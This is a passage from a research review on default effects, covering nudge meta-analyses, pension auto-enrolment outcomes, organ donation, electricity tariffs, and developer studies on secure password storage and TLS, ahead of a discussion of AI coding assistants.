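| All nudges | Maier and colleagues | Yes | 0.04 | 42% |

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) took a different view of defaults in another reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They used three other correction methods and got average effects for all nudges between −0.01 and 0.08, but named defaults as one of the few exceptions that could still be expected to have large and consistent effects. Their evidence for this exception was the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. Those results also had an *I*² of 98 per cent, which makes "consistent" a surprising description.

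Critics of both sides doubt that an average of such different things means much. In *Meaningless Means #1*, an article on the research methods blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked at the extreme results in the collection. The largest food effect, a *d* of 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study told them it had involved no nudge. They also objected to the corrected estimate that financial nudges have exactly zero effect, with no variation between studies. If that were right, a default in car insurance would have no more effect than a reminder that a borrower had signed an honour code. They suggested that researchers may skip default studies because everyone already expects a large effect, which would lower the published average.

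Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) raises a more technical objection. It points out that 91 per cent of the published effects are positive, and that the correction models assume true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If a model centres that curve near zero, it implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. But the published pattern would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The blog's own analysis, which uses only positive results, gives a corrected average of 0.37, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. Leaving out the negative results makes a positive average almost inevitable, so this doesn't settle how well a typical nudge works, but the objection does show that the figure of zero depends heavily on assuming a symmetrical curve.

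Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that 63 per cent of the effects in the same data were below the average, because a few very large ones raised it. The number of results also dropped sharply just below zero, which they took as a sign of substantial publication bias. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a larger analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive average effect for nudges, which was indistinguishable from zero after correction.

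The evidence for large default effects in pension plans still holds. Publication bias can't explain the gap between the two groups of Afghan employees, whom researchers assigned to defaults at random, though it can make such results look more typical than they are. The corrected average for structure nudges is a reason to expect an effect smaller than 0.68 from an untested default, but it is too imprecise and covers too many other kinds of nudge to replace that figure.

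### Academic and government trials

Publication bias is less of a problem when researchers can see every trial an organisation ran, including the failures. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic journals with those run by "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas, often for governments. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* reports that the average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the nudge units. Publication bias may explain much of the gap.

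A few unusual studies also affect the academic figure. Data Colada found that removing a single paper lowered it from 8.7 to 6.4. In that paper, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same apparently tripled the organic share. Data Colada doubted the result, partly because the researchers had not assigned shoppers at random.

Both averages cover nudges in general, so neither is an estimate for defaults. Government teams may also have fewer chances to test defaults than to test messages. A team that can rewrite a tax reminder may have no authority to change what happens when the taxpayer ignores it. Mertens and colleagues add that only 7 per cent of the studies DellaVigna and Linos analysed met the criteria for the Mertens analysis, partly because field trials often combine several techniques. The low figure for nudge units is therefore a reason for caution about published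 research on nudges, but it is little help in estimating the effect of an opt-out rule.

### Direction, size and transfer to a new setting

The direction of default effects is fairly reliable. Most studies found that more people ended up with an option when it was the default, and significant reversals were rare. Publication bias could have hidden some failures, but the largest effects in pensions and drug insurance are far too big for that bias to explain.

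The size of the effect is much less predictable. Jachimowicz and colleagues' interval of 0.53 to 0.83 is for the average effect, and a new default's effect could easily fall outside it. The interval and the number of studies imply that effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of very roughly 0.6. If effects follow a bell curve, about a third of defaults would have a *d* below 0.1 or above 1.3. With a starting rate of 40 per cent, those defaults would produce a final rate below 45 per cent or above 94 per cent.

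Individual studies differ even more. *How effective is nudging? #2*, a blog post about the data Mertens and colleagues collected, mentions a default with a *d* of 0.0002, or almost no effect. A copy of the data on R-universe, a site for statistical software, includes a field experiment with 105 people in which the share choosing an option rose from 6 to 100 per cent, a *d* of 2.65.

Applying these results to a new setting is harder still. Szaszi and colleagues write that researchers have "barely identified" the conditions under which nudges work. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper, reports that people's response to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. This fits the organ donation experiment, in which most people agreed to donate when they had to choose, and it may help explain why defaults have less effect where opinions are strong.

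Jachimowicz and colleagues ended their search in May 2017, years before tools such as GitHub Copilot appeared. They sorted the decisions they found into health, consumer and environmental ones, all quite different from a developer's decision about whether to keep a block of code. Applying the average of 27 points to a security setting would assume that developers resemble the people in those studies, have similar views about the option, and find it about as easy to notice and change. Comparing developers who start with the setting on, start with it off, or must answer a question about it before starting would test those assumptions.

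## How much of the effect reaches the outcome that matters

Most studies of defaults count how many people end up with an option, but an employer that automatically enrols its staff in a pension plan wants them to have more money when they retire. A default can change most people's choices and still have little effect on the intended outcome, because of what they do afterwards. Pension plans show this best because their administrators record contributions and withdrawals for years.

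### From joining a plan to having a pension

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studies nine American companies that changed their 401(k) defaults for new employees. It compares 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Four companies introduced automatic enrolment. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's contribution by 1 per cent of pay each year, up to a cap, unless the employee opts out. Three introduced both together.

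The researchers wanted one number for each employee that would reflect everything that happened to the money. They calculated the balance that remained after the employee left the company, assuming that investments grew by 5 per cent a year. Then they asked what steady contribution, with no employer money and no withdrawals, would have produced the same balance. If *b* is the final balance as a share of annual salary, *T* the number of months in the job and *r* the monthly growth factor (1.05 to the power 1/12), the equivalent contribution rate is

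*c* = 12*b*(*r* − 1)/(*r*^*T* − 1).

For example, a balance worth 3 per cent of salary is equivalent to contributing 2.9 per cent of pay if the employee stayed for one year, but only 0.9 per cent if they stayed for three.

The steady-state gain is the average difference in this rate between the two groups. It assumes that people who leave move to a company with the same rules and behave the same way there. The table shows how the estimate fell as the researchers replaced simple assumptions with employees' actual behavior. All figures are percentages of income, and each row keeps the corrections from the rows above.

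| What the estimate takes into account | Automatic enrolment | Automatic escalation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year behaviour, assuming 85 per cent accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
| Actual acceptance of the first escalation | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Five years of contributions | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer money that leavers forfeit | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

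Automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6 per cent of income, roughly a quarter of what the first year suggested. For escalation, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 0.3 per cent in August 2024 and revised it to 0.2 per cent in December. The gains are real but modest. Automatic enrolment increased saving by about a fifth compared with opt-in enrolment, and escalation increased it by about 4 per cent compared with automatic enrolment alone.

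### Where the savings went

Part of the gain disappeared because employees under opt-in kept joining, as at the companies described earlier, or raised their contributions faster. Employees also changed their contributions more often than the usual account of defaults implies. At the companies that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of those still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. One of these companies had the highest default rate of the four, 5 per cent of pay, but the gap in total contributions shrank from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent of income within a year. More employees were still contributing under automatic enrolment than under opt-in, so here too the default had probably held some contributions down.

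Job changes removed another part of the effect. Many employers match what their staff pay in, but employees own the match only after a minimum time in the job. At four of the nine companies, employees who left within three years kept none of it. Between 43 and 90 per cent of new employees, depending on the company and the year they were hired, left within five years. An employee who moves between two companies with escalating plans also starts again at the lowest contribution rate.

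Withdrawals reduced the effect the most. Employees who left their jobs cashed out an average of 42 per cent of their balance instead of moving it to another retirement account. The law at the time let employers close any account holding less than $1,000 and send the money to the former employee. More than 90 per cent of the money in such accounts left the retirement system, compared with about half in accounts of $1,000 to $5,000.

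Suppose an employee earning $30,000 is automatically enrolled at 3 per cent and leaves after a year. She has paid in $900, and her employer has matched it, but the match has not vested, so she forfeits it. Her $900 is below the threshold, so the company closes the account and posts her a cheque. A study of participation would count her as a success for the whole year, although she has no retirement savings from the job unless she puts the cheque into another retirement account.

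Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts like hers. As a result, the automatically enrolled group withdrew a larger share of its savings than the comparison group, by 8.5 percentage points on average. A few points matter more than they might seem to. If the groups save *A* and *B* and lose the fractions *m* and *n*, the gain that survives is

*A*(1 − *m*) − *B*(1 − *n*) = (*A* − *B*)(1 − *n*) − *A*(*m* − *n*).

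The last term applies the extra loss to everything the automatically enrolled group saved, not just to the additional savings. If that group saves 5.5 per cent of income and the other group saves 4 per cent, the gain is 1.5 points. If both groups then lose 40 per cent of their savings, a gain of 0.9 points remains. If the automatically enrolled group loses 48 per cent and the other loses 40 per cent, the remaining gain is less than 0.5 points.

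At one company, the share of employees contributing to savings was 72 percentage points higher under automatic enrolment in the fourth month, when they first became eligible, but the lasting gain in savings was about 0.2 per cent of income. The default contribution was only 2 per cent of pay, a fifth of the new employees had left by the fourth month, and about four in five would leave within five years.

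### Why escalation did so little

Opting out was the main problem for escalation. At the five companies that used escalation, contributions rose for an average of 40 per cent of the employees still there on the first escalation date. In a larger set of 21 companies, the average was 43 per cent on the first date, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third. Excluding employees who were already at or above the cap, and so had no increase to accept, raises the 43 per cent to 54 per cent.

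An earlier study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler put acceptance at about 85 per cent. For all but one of its plans, however, the data ended before the first increase was due, so they include only opt-outs made in advance. The investment company Vanguard reports 63 per cent for the plans it runs. When Choi and colleagues repeated their calculation with Vanguard's rates, the gain from escalation rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of income. They consider this estimate generous because it assumes that none of the additional people who accepted would have raised their contributions anyway. In their own data, most of those who accepted apparently would have raised them anyway, since the comparison group's contributions grew almost as quickly.

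Nine companies are a small sample, and the researchers didn't assign employees to the rules at random. But another study found a similar result. *Potential vs. Realized Savings Under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2018) followed employees at a large company for eight years after hiring. Automatic enrolment could have raised their retirement balances by 7 per cent of starting pay, but loans and withdrawals offset about 40 per cent of that. This left a gain of 4 to 5 per cent of a year's pay, or only about half a per cent for each year. Withdrawals initially offset relatively little of the increase among employees who stayed at the company.

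People may also offset a default in ways that pension records don't cover. Choi and colleagues cite British evidence that higher unsecured debt offset about 20 per cent of the pension savings from automatic enrolment. They also cite a credit card trial that made the option to automatically pay only the monthly minimum less prominent. The change had no effect on debt, because customers changed their behaviour in other ways.

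### Registered donors and transplants

Organ donation involves more steps between the default and the outcome. Even under an opt-out law (presumed consent), a transplant is possible only if the person dies in circumstances that allow it, usually in intensive care, and staff recognise in time that they could donate. In most countries, staff also ask the relatives, who can refuse. Relatives know what the person wanted if they signed up under an opt-in system, but can infer much less from the fact that someone didn't opt out.

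Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay (2006), in *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation*, examined organ donation after death in 22 countries over ten years. In regressions that controlled for other influences, including national income, religion and the number of deaths from road accidents and strokes, presumed-consent countries had donation rates roughly 25 to 30 per cent higher than other countries, enough to take a country from 15 donors per million people to about 19.

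Other comparisons are less favourable. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in donation after death between opt-in and opt-out systems, but fewer living donors in the opt-out countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker and colleagues, 2024) found no increase in donation after five countries switched from opt-in to opt-out.

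All of these methods have weaknesses. A country that cares enough about donation to adopt presumed consent may also spend more on transplant teams. A regression can adjust for such differences only if somebody has measured them, and with 22 countries it can't adjust for many. Spain, the usual example, passed a presumed-consent law in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise steeply only after 1989, when it set up a national organisation with coordinators in hospitals. Comparing the same country before and after a switch removes the stable differences between countries, but few countries have switched, and those that do often add publicity or hospital staff at the same time. The effect on transplants may be zero or a useful increase, but none of these studies suggests an effect close to the size of the gap in registrations between opt-in and opt-out countries.

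### Passive customers who used less electricity

In a trial in Sacramento, California, customers who had not chosen a new electricity tariff still responded to it. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, by Meredith Fowlie and colleagues, describes the trial, in which the city's electricity company randomly invited some households to opt in to new tariffs and placed others on them unless they opted out. The aim was to reduce demand between 4 and 7 pm, when electricity is most expensive to supply.

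Under one tariff, called critical peak pricing, electricity cost 75 cents per kilowatt-hour for three hours on twelve days each summer and slightly less than usual the rest of the time. The standard price was about 9 cents for the first 700 kilowatt-hours a month and 18 cents after that. The electricity company warned customers at least a day before each expensive period. About 20 per cent of households joined when they had to opt in, while 96 per cent started on the tariff when they had to opt out, and 89 per cent were still on it at the end of the second summer.

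The table shows how much households reduced their use in each hour of the expensive periods, compared with a control group on standard prices.

| Group | Reduction per household, in kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Everyone invited to opt in | 0.129 |
| Everyone placed on the tariff by default | 0.305 |
| Households that opted in | 0.658 |
| Households that stayed on the tariff by default | 0.330 |
| Passive households only | 0.242 |

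The passive households are those that would neither have opted in nor opted out. Nobody can identify them individually, because a household that stays on a default tariff might also have chosen it, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate their average response. The tariff covers both passive households and willing joiners in the opt-out group, but only willing joiners in the opt-in group. The difference between the two groups' average reductions, 0.176, must therefore come from the passive households. Dividing it by their share of the sample, a little over 70 per cent, gives an average reduction of about 0.24 per passive household. This assumes that willing joiners respond equally whether they sign up or the company places them on the tariff. If signing up makes people try harder, the true figure for passive households is higher.

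A passive household saved a little over a third as much as one that had opted in. But the default enrolled more than four times as many households, so the total reduction was more than twice as large. Passive households also saved more in the second summer than in the first, while those that had opted in saved less. Under a second tariff, which charged 27 cents in the same hours every weekday, the default again produced a larger total reduction, but by a smaller margin.

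The researchers estimated what the electricity company would gain over ten years if it offered each tariff to all its residential customers. With default enrollment, critical peak pricing would save over $55 million more than it cost, and the weekday tariff over $23 million. With opt-in enrollment, critical peak pricing would barely cover its costs and the weekday tariff would lose money.

The households had given little thought to the choice of tariff but responded to the price, and the researchers suggest that the second decision was easier. To work out whether a new tariff would save money, a household had to predict its use hour by hour, for a likely gain of a few dollars a month. Once on the tariff, customers received warnings before the expensive days, and the company offered them a display showing the current price. Some may have needed to act only once, by reprogramming a thermostat.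 That could explain why passive households also used less between 4 and 7 pm on ordinary days, even though their electricity was slightly cheaper than usual then.

The tariff also kept affecting households long after they had ignored the choice. In the pension plans, a single withdrawal could undo years of saving, much as a later code change can undo a secure default.

### Tax refunds that people had already planned to spend

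Some defaults don't even change the initial choice. *When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a default would get low-income Americans to save part of their tax refunds. The 2010 experiment took place at eight centres near Philadelphia where volunteers prepare tax returns for free. The 259 participants had an average income of about $18,000 and were due an average refund of about $1,900.

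Near the end of the appointment, the volunteer gave each participant a worksheet about US savings bonds. In the opt-in version, participants could write down how much of the refund to put into bonds. In the opt-out version, the volunteer had circled about 10 per cent of the refund, and that amount would go into bonds unless the participant wrote a different one. The two versions alternated on each volunteer's pad.

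About 9 per cent of participants bought bonds under opt-in, and the default made no detectable difference. The confidence interval allowed for an increase of at most about 8 percentage points, which rules out an effect close to the 49 points in Madrian and Shea's pension study. An 8-point increase would still have nearly doubled the number of buyers, so the experiment doesn't show that the default was useless.

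The most likely explanation is that people already had plans for the money. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about their refund expected to spend it, and nearly 70 per cent said they had trouble paying bills. Someone with credit card debt may have been right to refuse a bond that paid less interest than the card charged. When the researchers asked the volunteers why clients resisted the bonds, 79 per cent of responses, weighted by number of clients, rated existing spending plans as important. Half also cited a lack of knowledge about bonds, so unfamiliarity may have contributed.

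Timing may also matter. Unlike employees in a pension plan, these participants had to decide before the appointment ended, and the worksheet was in front of them, so few can have missed the choice. This left little room for delay or inattention. The default could still work as advice or through a reluctance to change what was on the page, but neither had much effect, even though the advice seemed to come from a trusted tax service.

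Employees can also reject a pension default that is set too high. Bronchetti and colleagues cite a British company that set its default contribution at 12 per cent of pay, and only about a quarter of employees kept it. Most of the same employees kept the default investment fund, so they weren't simply people who liked to manage their own money.

### Overdrafts that banks wanted to sell

A default can also fail because somebody profits when people opt out of it. American banks earn fees when they let customers overdraw their accounts. Since 2010, a federal rule has barred them from charging these fees on cash machine withdrawals and everyday debit card payments unless the customer has agreed to the service, so the default is no overdraft cover.

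Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, argues that protective defaults are unlikely to work when companies have both the motive and the means to move people out of them, unless other regulation supports the default. Policymakers had hoped to copy the success of automatic enrolment in pensions, but an employer usually gains little by talking staff out of a pension, while a bank loses income for every customer who keeps the overdraft default. A Credit Slips blog post about the same research, also titled *When Nudges Fail* (2013), reports that banks made keeping the default more trouble than leaving it. A bank could, for example, ask customers at every login until they agreed to leave it.

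The share of customers who keep a default can also be misleading because, as Willis points out, the people who leave may be those it would have helped most. Suppose that 10 in every 100 customers overdraw often and pay 90 per cent of the fees. If a bank persuades only those 10 to accept overdraft cover, 90 per cent of customers keep the default of no cover, but total fees fall by only 10 per cent. The bank can then cite the default as evidence that customers are free to choose and already have protection. Credit Slips similarly argues that such a default can look helpful while mainly reducing the political pressure for stronger rules.

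### People who already knew the subject

Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2012), in *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, tested a default on participants at a conference of environmental economists, who knew the subject unusually well. Participants could pay to offset the carbon emissions from their journey, and changing the default had no significant effect on how many did.

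The environmental economists in this experiment probably understood offsets and had already decided whether offsets were worth buying, so they didn't need to treat the default as advice. But they may also have had stronger opinions about offsets than other travellers, and the experiment can't separate what they knew from how much they cared. It also doesn't show that the same people would examine the default investment fund in their own pension.

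### When a default is likely to fail

The switching-cost model can connect these failures. Let *B* be how much better off a person expects to be with an option, and *s* the cost of switching. A person takes the option when it is opt-in if *B* is greater than *s*, and leaves it when it is the default if *B* is less than −*s*. The default effect is the share of people for whom *B* lies between −*s* and *s*, who don't care enough either way to switch.

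People's choices depend on the gain they expect, which may differ from the gain they would receive. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* found that the money a household stood to save barely predicted whether it took the tariff, so the paper estimated the gains households expected. It assumed that these expectations followed a bell curve and that everyone had the same switching cost. With a switching cost of $10, the choices in Sacramento fit an average expected gain of $3.53 with a standard deviation of $7.73. The first row below uses those figures, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

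| Situation | Take the option under opt-in | Keep it under opt-out | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento estimates | 20% | 96% | 76 points |
| Expected gains vary twice as much | 34% | 81% | 47 points |
| The average person expects to lose $20 | 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| Switching costs $2 instead of $10 | 58% | 76% | 18 points |
| Somebody pays people $15 to leave the default | 20% | 42% | 22 points |

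Strong preferences weaken a default. If people disagree sharply, more of them will act to get what they want, as in the second row. If nearly everyone dislikes an option, as the taxpayers with bills to pay seem to have done, most will refuse it whether or not it is the default.

Expertise works mainly by making it easier to decide, as in the fourth row, but it may also strengthen preferences, as the conference participants suggest.

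If switching were free and nobody interfered, 68 per cent of households in this model would choose the tariff. In the last row, a $15 payment from an opponent reduces the share who keep it to 42 per cent, even though it is the default, so the opponent has more influence than the party that set the default. A bank can achieve this without offering money by making overdraft cover so tiresome to refuse that accepting it seems easier.

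## Whether developers kept secure defaults before AI assistants

Unlike bank customers and pension savers, developers change settings and rewrite other people's code as part of their job. Security engineers have nevertheless recommended secure defaults to them for half a century, but have seldom tested whether developers keep those defaults. The most detailed experiments, on password storage, mostly tested a secure option that developers had to find and use, which is weaker than a secure default.

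### An old principle with little testing

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for fail-safe defaults in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It concerns mistakes by a system's designers, not users' tendency to leave settings unchanged. In any large system, the designers will give some files too little thought. A neglected file stays closed if the system refuses access unless a rule allows it, but is open to everyone if the system allows access unless a rule forbids it. A programming error in the first kind of system tends to lock out somebody who should have access, which people quickly notice, while an error in the second tends to let in somebody who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

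Insecure password storage is also easy to miss, and a secure default prevents it only if developers keep that default. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, is more relevant to whether they do: protection should be easy enough that people apply it "routinely and automatically".

Early evidence that people keep software defaults came from consumers. *Influencing Software Usage* (Cranor and Wright, 1998) cites a figure from Netscape, which made a popular web browser and reported that 40 per cent of visitors to its website came there because they had not changed their default home page. Because this is a share of visitors, it doesn't show how many browser users kept the default.

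Ruohonen reviewed 148 papers on safe and secure defaults and found little empirical research. Most of the papers start from insecure settings, such as a router with a weak factory password, and many propose a better design. Some assert that people keep insecure settings because of bias or lack of skill. Ruohonen regards such claims as more or less "folklore", apart from those in a few surveys and experiments. The studies that measured behaviour had mixed results. In one, 83 per cent of students had not changed their passwords, while another found that people often changed their wireless network settings. Ruohonen searched only two computing libraries, so the review may have missed relevant work in psychology and economics.

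Lawmakers have acted without waiting for better evidence. As Ruohonen notes, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most information technology products and requires them to come "with a secure by default configuration".

### Storing passwords with and without a request

Researchers at the University of Bonn ran a series of password experiments with developers. In the first, 20 computer science students had a working day to build the registration function for a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how usable some Java tools were, and didn't mention security.

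They also varied the framework. Half of each group used Spring, which includes a ready-made function for salting and hashing passwords. The rest used JavaServer Faces (JSF), where they had to write that code themselves or add a library.

None of the ten students who were not asked for security protected the passwords. Of the ten who were asked, seven at least hashed the passwords, but only four reached six points on the seven-point scale, the score that Naiakshina and colleagues count as secure. One student who had ignored the request gave laziness as the reason.

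Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues then kept 18 of these students and added 22 more for *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), so combining the two sets of results would count most of the first group twice. The table gives the results for all 40 students. It also includes a later experiment with freelance developers, which Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues openly advertised as academic research (*Replication*).

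| Participants | Framework | Secure without a request | Secure with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | JSF | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Students | Spring | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Freelancers | JSF or Spring | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

Here, a student's work counts as "secure" if they hashed the passwords at all. If we require six points, all seven Spring students still pass, but only two of the five JSF students do.

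The request mainly affected whether students attempted secure storage. Fourteen of the 20 who received it tried, compared with two of the 20 who didn't receive it, and both of those gave up. In the first experiment, eight of the ten students without a request said the task hadn't required security or they hadn't known that it did. One noticed the omission only when filling in the final questionnaire.

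Students in a laboratory may not care about imaginary users, and 15 of the 28 who had not stored passwords securely said they would have done so for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers online to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photographs. Only one said he had suspected a study.

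The freelancers' code was about as good as the students'. Asking for security again had a statistically significant effect, but offering €200 instead of €100 did not. Some freelancers used Base64 to protect passwords, although it is an encoding that anyone can reverse. Sophos News (2019) reports that only 15 of the 43 used a salt. Some of those 15 may have needed a reminder, because the researchers wrote back to ask for secure storage whenever someone submitted plain text.

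The students' claims about real employers therefore look optimistic, as do similar claims by freelancers. After first submitting an insecure solution, some freelancers said they would store passwords securely without being asked. In the advertised experiment, the security request raised the share of secure submissions from 24 to 68 per cent, a gain of 44 points compared with the students' 60.

*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) also describes an experiment with 36 developers who worked for companies. They produced significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings, but asking them for security still helped, and the framework still made a difference.

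Naiakshina's group describes a study by Acar and colleagues in which GitHub users did much better without being asked for security. Of the 307 participants, 162 stored login details securely, and only 17 per cent used plain text. They had more experience than the students and a much narrower task, which was to complete a single function whose stated purpose was storing the details. The students had to attend to security while getting a form, a framework and a database working together. Ordinary development is probably closer to the students' task, but the GitHub result is a reason not to treat the students' zero as typical of all developers.

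### A secure function that developers must call

Spring's default for passwords is plain text, and secure storage is opt-in. If a developer saves a password in the same way as a name or an email address, the database receives plain text. Spring's password-hashing function generates a random salt and runs bcrypt with a work factor of 10 by default, but only when the developer calls it.

This explains why Spring didn't help the ten students who had it but had received no request. None of them used its function. Ten students are too few to rule out a small benefit. Even if a quarter of such students normally used the function, about one in 18 groups of ten would include nobody who did. Understanding hashing wasn't enough either. In the first experiment, all five students who had Spring but no request showed a good understanding of hashing in interviews, yet all five had stored passwords in plain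 text. Another student, who did receive the request, could explain neither hashing nor salting correctly but scored six points by using Spring's function.

Students who called the function kept its default settings. All three in the first experiment left the cost at 10 and used the built-in salt. Spring also offered scrypt, a stronger, memory-intensive function that was just as easy to select, but the official guide recommended bcrypt and nobody chose scrypt. The three JSF students who attempted hashing had to choose their own settings, and they used one, 1,000 and 20,000 rounds. The researchers didn't vary Spring's settings at random, so the students might not have accepted different ones. But the results suggest that developers who have decided to use a security function will often accept its defaults.

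Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of the same web application, each built in 30 hours by a team of three professionals. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, the frameworks' automatic features were effective at preventing vulnerabilities in general, but not at securing passwords. Many of the frameworks supported password storage, but developers had to switch it on, and the same teams that benefited from the automatic features almost never did. Nine programs are a small sample.

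The hired-freelancer study also supports the point that having security tools at hand is not enough to make developers store passwords securely. The researchers accidentally sent the first 17 freelancers project files that already imported two of Java's security packages. They worried that the imports would reveal what they were studying, but none of those freelancers who weren't asked for security stored the passwords securely.

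### Code that developers copied from the web

Before AI assistants, many developers got working code from tutorials and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. These examples acted as unofficial defaults because developers could paste them in and leave them unchanged.

In the larger experiment, all 12 students who hashed passwords had copied the code from websites, and none of the 23 students who didn't copy password-storage code hashed them. Nine of the 12 scored six points, and all nine had found pages with up-to-date methods. Naiakshina and colleagues suggest that Spring's good settings helped mainly through these pages, since the students rarely found the function on their own.

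Some of the other students inherited faults from what they copied. One used a 2013 tutorial with 1,000 rounds of hashing, when NIST recommended at least 10,000. Another combined code from four websites. One piece, from Stack Overflow, relied on the developer to supply a salt but didn't include code to generate one. The student left the salt out and scored only two points. With a complete example, the student would not have had to make a decision about the salt.

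Two students started with web examples that saved passwords in plain text. One had received the security request and installed a bcrypt library, scoring six points. The other had received no request and added nothing. In the earlier formula, the request affected *f*, the fraction of insecure code that developers fix. Two people are far too few to estimate *f*, but their cases illustrate that the code developers start with doesn't fully determine the code they keep.

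In an experiment published in 2016, Acar and colleagues gave 54 developers an unfinished Android app and four security-related tasks. Some could use only Stack Overflow, some only books and some only the official Android documentation, while others could use anything. Developers restricted to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code. The experiment resembles a change in an assistant's unprompted output, since the researchers controlled which examples developers saw and then judged the code they wrote. But the sources also differed in style, length and ease of searching, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of making the examples safer.

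Fischer and colleagues examined 1.3 million Android apps and found code from Stack Overflow in 15.4 per cent of them. In nearly all of those apps, at least one of the copied snippets was insecure.

Whether copying helps depends on the quality of the example and on what the developer would otherwise have done. Copying helped the Bonn students because those who didn't copy any password code left passwords in plain text, so even a mediocre example was an improvement. The developers in the 2016 experiment, by contrast, would have had other good sources if the researchers had not restricted them to Stack Overflow.

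### Encryption libraries and Android apps

A library can leave developers fewer security decisions by offering fewer functions and presetting more of their options. In another study, Acar and colleagues asked Python developers to complete short encryption tasks with one of five libraries. Simpler libraries helped, but so did documentation with plenty of examples. For most of the libraries, fewer than 80 per cent of the solutions were secure. In 20 per cent of the working solutions, participants wrongly believed their code was secure.

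The five libraries differed in many ways besides their defaults, so these results can't isolate the effect of a default. Ruohonen quotes the paper as endorsing further work on simpler libraries with secure defaults. Even a strong method helps little if developers struggle to set it up. Wijayarathna and Arachchilage identified 63 usability problems when they had ten developers use one library's version of scrypt to improve an application's password storage.

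Published Android apps provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Apps can use TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, to protect information they send over the internet. Fahl and colleagues found that 53.8 per cent of the apps they analysed didn't use Android's TLS functions at all. Of the apps that used HTTPS, which secures web connections with TLS, 17 per cent contained dangerous code that weakened this protection.

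These failures need different remedies. Turning encryption on by default would protect traffic from apps whose developers had never thought about it, but it would not help users of an app whose developer had deliberately or mistakenly disabled part of the check. In later work, Fahl and colleagues interviewed developers who had made TLS mistakes and traced the problems partly to the design of the programming interface. They then built a framework that prevented developers from writing insecure TLS code, which is closer to a mandate than a default.

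Egele and colleagues examined more than 11,000 Android apps that used encryption functions and found that 88 per cent contained at least one of six common errors. Even developers who choose to use a security feature can therefore often make mistakes when they have to put it together themselves.

### Warning developers about insecure code

A software maker can also let developers write insecure code and then warn them about it. Gorski and colleagues tested this in a controlled online experiment with 53 GitHub users. They modified a programming library to show a warning and security advice when developers used it insecurely. Naiakshina and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the developers who received the warning and advice improved their insecure code.

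This is a strong result for a message that developers could ignore, but about a quarter of them did not improve their code. Improved code may also still be insecure. The percentage can't be compared directly with the password results because the tasks and participants were different.

In the earlier formula, a secure default raises *w*, the share of code that is secure to begin with, while a warning raises *f*. Suppose that 40 per cent of an assistant's code is secure and that warnings lead developers to fix 73 per cent of the rest. If they break nothing, 84 per cent of the accepted code is secure. A default could match this without warnings only by making 84 per cent of the original code secure, assuming that developers then left it alone. (This treats the share of developers who improved their code as if it were the share of insecure code that developers fixed, which is generous to the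 warning.)

A warning reaches a developer who has just made a specific mistake, and it can explain the problem so that the developer may avoid it next time. But it only works if a program detects the mistake and the developer understands the message, finds a fix and decides that the fix is worth the time.

Developers need advice on how to fix insecure code as much as they need a warning about it. In a pilot for the hired-freelancer study, one developer submitted a page that stored passwords in plain text. The researchers asked for secure storage without explaining how to do it. After another 38 hours, the developer sent back a version that encrypted the passwords with a key. Anyone who stole that key could recover every password. A slow, salted hash would have prevented this. If a default had produced the right code at the start, the developer would not have had to diagnose the problem or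 choose a fix.

### When developers keep a secure default

Developers seem most likely to keep a secure default when it works without any set-up. The automatic protections in web frameworks worked this way, and so did the salt and cost settings inside Spring's password function. Ruohonen cites a similar result from a study of two-factor authentication. Participants were happy to use it when it was part of registration, but would not take the steps to add it later.

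The default also has to let developers finish their work. Most of the Bonn students, including those who had received the security request, concentrated on making the registration page work before they thought about security. Six of the 20 with the request never attempted secure storage, and all six blamed technical difficulties. One had spent so long on database errors that they had no attention left for hashing. Another student, without the request, had a working page that hashed passwords, but accidentally deleted some of the code and couldn't fix the resulting errors. This student handed in a working version that stored passwords insecurely.

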